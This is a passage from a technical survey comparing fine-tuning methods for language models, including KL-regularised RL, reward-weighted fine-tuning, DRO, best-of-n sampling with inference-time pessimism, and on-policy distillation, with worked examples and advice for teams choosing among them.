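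Ordinary gradient steps, however, can widen the gap between the two solutions. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, the gradient for each score is proportional to the response's current probability, so the more common solution gains faster. When the policy reaches 90% accuracy, the two solutions have probabilities of about 86% and 4%, a ratio of 20 to 1. The KL divergence from the original is 2.1 nats, barely above the minimum of 2.0 for that accuracy. *DAPO* reports a similar narrowing in its early runs, where some groups of sampled responses became nearly identical.

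Some researchers change the penalty instead of removing it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tries measures that compare the policy with the reference model on the reference model's responses. One is KL(π_ref ‖ π). Unlike the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), it grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving a response that the reference model would write approaches zero.

Correctness-conditioned KL regularisation (CoKL), proposed in the 2026 work on plasticity, is more selective. KL(π_ref ‖ π) splits into three parts, which measure changes in the total probability of being correct, in the relative probabilities of the correct responses, and in the relative probabilities of the wrong ones. CoKL penalises only the second kind of change. In the example, the policy could move all of its probability from wrong answers to right ones without penalty, as long as the ratio between the two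 correct solutions stayed at 3 to 1.

In experiments on models of several sizes, CoKL balanced new and old abilities better than existing penalties. But it needs correct responses from the original model and a program that can recognise them, so it does not directly protect abilities that no program can check reliably, such as tactful conversation.

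## How do these methods compare with other ways of fine-tuning?

The data a team has limits which fine-tuning methods it can use. Example responses without scores allow only imitation. Scored responses, preference pairs and programs that check answers each allow further methods. Some of the simplest methods already contain a behaviour constraint, because they learn only from responses in the data.

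### Imitation, filtering and reward weighting

SFT needs good example responses but no rewards. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared it with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a benchmark with an automatic checker. One pass of SFT on correct answers raised the average score on hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. Fifteen steps is too few to judge GRPO, but the result is a good reason to start with SFT when correct examples are available.

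Reinforcement learning can work better than imitating a stronger model. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge reached 84.2% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from a 120-billion-parameter model reached 81.9% and also made the model worse at mathematics.

Instead of keeping only the best responses, as filtered fine-tuning does, reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps all of them and multiplies each one's imitation loss by its reward. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, derive this from the expected reward of a new policy, which equals the average of u · r over the recorded data, where u = π/π_b. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, the expected reward is at least

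average of r · log π(y|x) + a constant,

provided that rewards are never negative. The two sides are equal when π = π_b. With unlimited data, any policy that improves the weighted loss therefore also earns more reward than the behaviour policy.

The best policy under this loss multiplies each response's probability by its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two equally common responses have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, their new probabilities are 60% and 40%, while a filter that kept only the better one would give 100% and 0%. Reward weighting is therefore quite conservative, but how strongly it favours the better response depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Rewards of 10 and 9 would give the same two responses probabilities of 53% and 47%, but subtracting 9 from both rewards would change these to 100% and 0%.

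A standardised version, SWiFt, takes each dialogue's reward, subtracts the average for the same starting context and divides by the standard deviation, so it needs several dialogues per context. Below-average dialogues get negative weights, so the lower bound no longer holds, and long training could push their probabilities towards zero without limit.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three-step conversations with a scripted user. GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and all the methods used these scores. The table gives accuracy, then the average GPT-4o score, for ARC and MMLU, which are sets of multiple-choice questions, and for CoSQL, a set of database questions. In these runs, the model also had to write out its reasoning.

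| Training | ARC | MMLU | CoSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7%, 6.47 | 27.7%, 5.87 | 20.0%, 5.65 |
| Filtered | 69.9%, 6.67 | 60.0%, 5.34 | 61.7%, 5.28 |
| Reward-weighted | 78.9%, 7.12 | 71.0%, 5.59 | 65.0%, 4.91 |
| SWiFt | 79.9%, 7.19 | 70.3%, 5.59 | 65.0%, 4.87 |
| DPO on final answers | 64.7%, 5.72 | 63.9%, 4.77 | 51.7%, 4.34 |

SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons. But on MMLU and CoSQL, the untrained model had the highest GPT-4o score, which is the reward that training was supposed to raise. GPT-4o also rated the untrained model's MMLU answers as slightly more accurate than SWiFt's. Much of the measured gain in accuracy may therefore come from learning the expected answer format. The DPO baseline is weak because it answered without the conversation as input.

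### DRO: one scored response per prompt

Companies often have logs in which each prompt has one response and a rating, such as a thumbs up. DPO cannot use such logs because it needs two responses to cancel the unknown Z(x). Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, propose direct reward optimisation (DRO), which learns that term with a value network. It minimises the average over recorded responses of

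½ · [ r(x, y) − V(x) − β · log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ]².

This is the same relation that OREO uses, applied to whole responses instead of tokens. V(x) accounts for how easy the prompt is. With β = 1, a response with a reward of 1 to a prompt with V(x) = 0.2 should become 2.2 times as likely. If the value network wrongly estimates V(x) as 1.5, the same response should become about 40% less likely. Each prompt may appear only once, so the value network has to generalise from similar prompts.

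Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal KL-penalised policy is the only solution to DRO's objective if the data and the reference model have the same support. A finite dataset never meets this condition. DRO's penalty also applies only to recorded responses, so DRO, like DPO, can fail to penalise drift towards responses outside the dataset.

The experiments used UltraFeedback and T5 models, with PaLM 2 as judge. Against Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), an earlier method for single responses, DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model. However, DRO was trained on the full numerical scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above its batch's average, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better on actual thumbs-up data. DRO also needs a second network for values. Sharing one network between the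 policy and values cut its win rate against the SFT model from 76.6% to 55.5%.

### Best-of-n sampling and inference-time pessimism

Best-of-n sampling requires no policy training, but it can exploit reward errors just as training does. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far it falls short of a good policy with coverage coefficient C. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about

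C/n + ε · √n,

up to constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks because more samples make it likelier that one is good. The second grows because picking the best of n can make a response up to n times more likely, including one that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the reference model writes a good response 50% of the time, a poor one 49.9% of the time and a worthless one 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these responses 0.8, 0.2 and, by mistake, 1. Best-of-10 returns the worthless response about 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost always returns it. A small n works well here, but nobody would know the right n in advance.

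Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{ 0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β },

where r̂ is the reward model's score. The procedure has three steps.

1. Draw n responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} over these responses is 1.
3. Go through the responses in random order, accepting each with a probability proportional to that quantity, and return the first one accepted.

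In the example, β = 0.1 gives λ = 0.60. The worthless response becomes about four times as likely, at 0.4%, and the good one rises to 99.6%. Drawing more samples makes the calculation more accurate but does not make the worthless response any more likely. At β = 0.02 its probability is still only 1.2%, whereas the KL-penalised optimum at the same β would give it a probability of 98%. The drawback is that a rare response that deserved a score of 1 would also stay at 0.4% at β = 0.1.

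With a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most proportional to ε · √C, which is the best any method can guarantee from the same information. In some cases, the shortfall of best-of-n is at least proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best n. If ε is 0.001, the first bound is 0.001 and the second is 0.01, ignoring constants.

The experiments used school and competition mathematics problems, and MMLU questions on mathematics and chemistry. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unaided Phi-3-Mini model. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, and inference-time pessimism used the best β.

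| Task and reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, weakest reward model (OASST) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K, largest reward model (ArmoRM) | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU, OASST | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| MMLU, ArmoRM | +16.2 | +21.1 |
| MATH, OASST | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| MATH, ArmoRM | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better when β was tuned and n was fixed. Yu and colleagues call the chi-squared rule overly conservative because it restrains every rare response, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. They also note that the rule seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. It mainly protects against choosing n badly.

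### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a stronger model, the teacher. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes, the student writes a response, and each token earns

log π_teacher − log π_student.

A token with a probability of 20% under the student and 5% under the teacher receives a reward of −1.4. Maximising the average reward minimises the student's KL divergence from the teacher. The objective is therefore only the KL penalty from RLHF, with the teacher as the reference model.

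In on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own mistakes, which it doesn't do in SFT on the teacher's responses, but it also learns the teacher's faults. The teacher can also be unreliable on unfamiliar text. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the teacher's guidance gets worse further into the student's response. For this reason, *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues for checking the teacher's scores on text the student has written.

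Each token gets its own feedback, but the teacher has to process every response. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary take a lot of storage and bandwidth, so many implementations request only the probability of the token the student chose.

### The methods compared

The table includes the main methods from earlier sections. "Scorer" means a reward model, an AI judge or a checking program.

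| Method | Data needed | What has to be reliable | Typical failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example responses | The examples | Repeats their mistakes | One training run |
| Filtered or reward-weighted fine-tuning | Scored responses | The scores | Credits luck and stays close to the data | One training run |
| DRO | One scored response per prompt | The scores and the value network | Misjudges how hard a prompt is | A second network |
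| ILQL and Q-SFT | Scored texts or dialogues | Token values | Poor values on long, complex text | Value training and an extra model when generating |
| DPO | Preference pairs | The pairs' coverage of what the policy will write | Moves probability to responses outside the pairs | One training run with a reference model |
| χPO | Preference pairs, ideally from the reference model | The reference model's probabilities as a guide to coverage | Holds back good responses that the reference model rarely writes | About the same as DPO |
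| PPO or GRPO with a KL penalty | Prompts and a scorer | Scores on new responses | Reward overoptimisation | Generating responses throughout training |
| Best-of-n | Prompts and a scorer | Scores on rare responses | Gets worse as n grows | n responses per request |
| Inference-time pessimism | Prompts and a scorer | Scores on common responses | Passes over rare good responses | Many responses per request |
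| On-policy distillation | Prompts and a stronger teacher | The teacher's probabilities on the student's text | Copies the teacher's faults | Generation by the student and scoring by the teacher |

The table omits AI-written feedback and written principles because they change where the scores or preferences come from, not how training uses them. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model compares responses against a written list of principles, and its choices replace human preferences. Those choices could train a reward model for PPO or be used directly in DPO. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same GPT-4o scores for filtering, reward weighting and DPO. AI labels are cheap enough to improve coverage, but any bias in the judge affects every method that uses its labels. Where a program can check the answers, *Mellum2 Technical Report* favors this over a learned reward model, because noise from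 the reward model could dominate training.

### Why train a reward model first?

A reward model cannot add information about what people prefer, because it learns from the same pairs that DPO uses directly. Swamy and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if optimisation is exact and both models can represent the same reward functions. But in their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less preference data.

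One proposed explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model may learn more from the preference pairs than a policy does. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO also learns a reward, but it has to express it through token probabilities, which depend on everything that could follow each token.

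Several results fit this account. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its responses almost as well as reward models of the same size as the policy. Nearly tripling the online training set with extra prompts hardly helped, so more samples alone do not explain the benefit.

Swamy and colleagues then removed the supposed advantage in two ways. For two-word summaries, where writing is about as simple as judging, online training added about 1 point at most. It added nothing when the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model cannot predict overlap with a summary it has never seen. Any theory in which online training needs a good reward model would therefore predict the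 same outcome.

The explanation also does not cover every gap. Online training did better in Tang and colleagues' test with shuffled pairs and in mathematics with a checking program, even though the offline runs used the same source of scores. Fresh samples must therefore matter in some cases. Scale may matter too. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code and found that offline training did worse than guessing at 1.5 billion parameters but was competitive with semi-online training at larger sizes.

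Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two-stage route can also do worse than DPO. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimal policy. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy can represent the optimal policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward. Using a small reward model to guide a large policy could therefore be a disadvantage.

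Their analysis of limited data supports Swamy and colleagues. If only k of d features affect the reward, DPO's error with n preference pairs is at least proportional to d/n, whereas a reward model that exploits the small number of relevant features can reach about (k log d)/n. With 1,000 features, 5 of them relevant, and 10,000 pairs, these errors are 0.1 and 0.003, ignoring constants. The advantage depends on the reward having few relevant features and on the training method finding a solution that uses only those few.

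### A company with 50,000 support dialogues

Suppose a company has 50,000 logged support dialogues, each marked solved or unsolved, and no simulator of its customers. Half concern passwords, and agents solved 95% of these. The other half are billing disputes, of which agents solved 30%.

SFT on all the dialogues would teach the model to imitate the agents, including their failures. Filtering would keep 31,250 solved dialogues, but only 24% of them concern billing, so most of the training would go to problems that almost any reply solves. Reward weighting would be equivalent to filtering, because the rewards are all 0 or 1. SWiFt would need several dialogues from the same starting point, which the log doesn't contain.

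DRO could use the failures and adjust for difficulty. If the value network learned the two solution rates, DRO with β = 1 would make replies from solved billing disputes 79% more likely and those from solved password problems only 3% more likely. ILQL or Q-SFT could in principle learn which early replies lead to success many turns later, but their mixed results on small models make them a risky first choice.

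DPO needs preference pairs, and the records contain none. PPO or GRPO could write a new reply to a recorded conversation, but the company would not know how the customer would have responded. A model that predicts outcomes could score the reply, or choose among several in best-of-n sampling, but both uses risk exploiting the predictor's errors. On-policy distillation could teach clearer writing, but it could teach which offers settle a billing dispute only if the teacher model could already identify them.

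The company should start with filtered fine-tuning and give billing disputes more weight. DRO is the best candidate to compare with it, but in a small live trial, because Richemond and colleagues tested DRO only on single responses. No method could learn from this log whether an offer that no agent made would work. If the best agents received the easiest cases, no method could reliably separate the effect of good replies from the effect of easy customers either.

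### A team with 50,000 preference pairs

Suppose a team has 50,000 preference pairs and can generate as many responses as it likes, but cannot easily get more human judgements. With SFT on the preferred responses, the model would not learn what made the others worse. With DPO, it would learn from both responses in each pair, but not from new mistakes the policy makes during training. χPO would be a safer choice if the team had to train entirely offline and its own reference model had written the pairs.

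The team can sample from its model, so it should hold back some preference pairs for testing, train a reward model on the rest, and use that reward model for online or semi-online DPO with a KL penalty. GRPO would also work. Bradley-Terry scores include an unknown constant for each prompt, but it cancels because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. DRO could absorb the constant in V(x), while the weights in plain reward weighting would change with it. On-policy distillation would need a teacher and would not use the pairs.

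A small best-of-n experiment can test the reward model before training. The team could generate 64 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and ask people to compare the best of 8 with the best of 64. If people prefer the best of 8, the reward model is failing within about 3 nats of the reference model, and the team should improve it first. If the reward model passes, an independent judge should still decide when to stop training, because online training can move much further from the reference model. With 50,000 pairs, the bound by Aouad and colleagues rules out useful gains beyond about 11.5 nats, and the limit is usually lower.

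If other models wrote the response pairs, the KL penalty gives less protection, and the team should spend any budget for new labels on its own model's responses. Online training could find better combinations of the qualities the annotators compared, but it could not learn about a quality their choices did not reflect.

### What no constraint can fix

A behaviour constraint preserves the reference model's faults along with its strengths. Suppose 90% of the reference model's refusals are needlessly harsh and tone does not affect the reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty then keeps the 9-to-1 ratio of harsh to polite refusals. At β = 0.1, polite refusals would need a reward 0.22 higher than harsh ones to become equally likely. Raising β makes the fault harder to remove, as does using χPO or a support constraint if polite refusals are rare enough in the data.

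Pessimistic rewards and behaviour constraints also cannot correct a reward that is wrong on well-covered responses. If annotators consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, thousands of comparisons will support the wrong preference, and neither method will stop the policy from following it. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that relies on the reward model will, in some cases, fall short of a policy with coverage coefficient C by at least ¼ · ε · √C, however many responses it samples. The only way to lower that limit is to make the reward more accurate (a smaller ε), which requires better labels or a better way to check responses.
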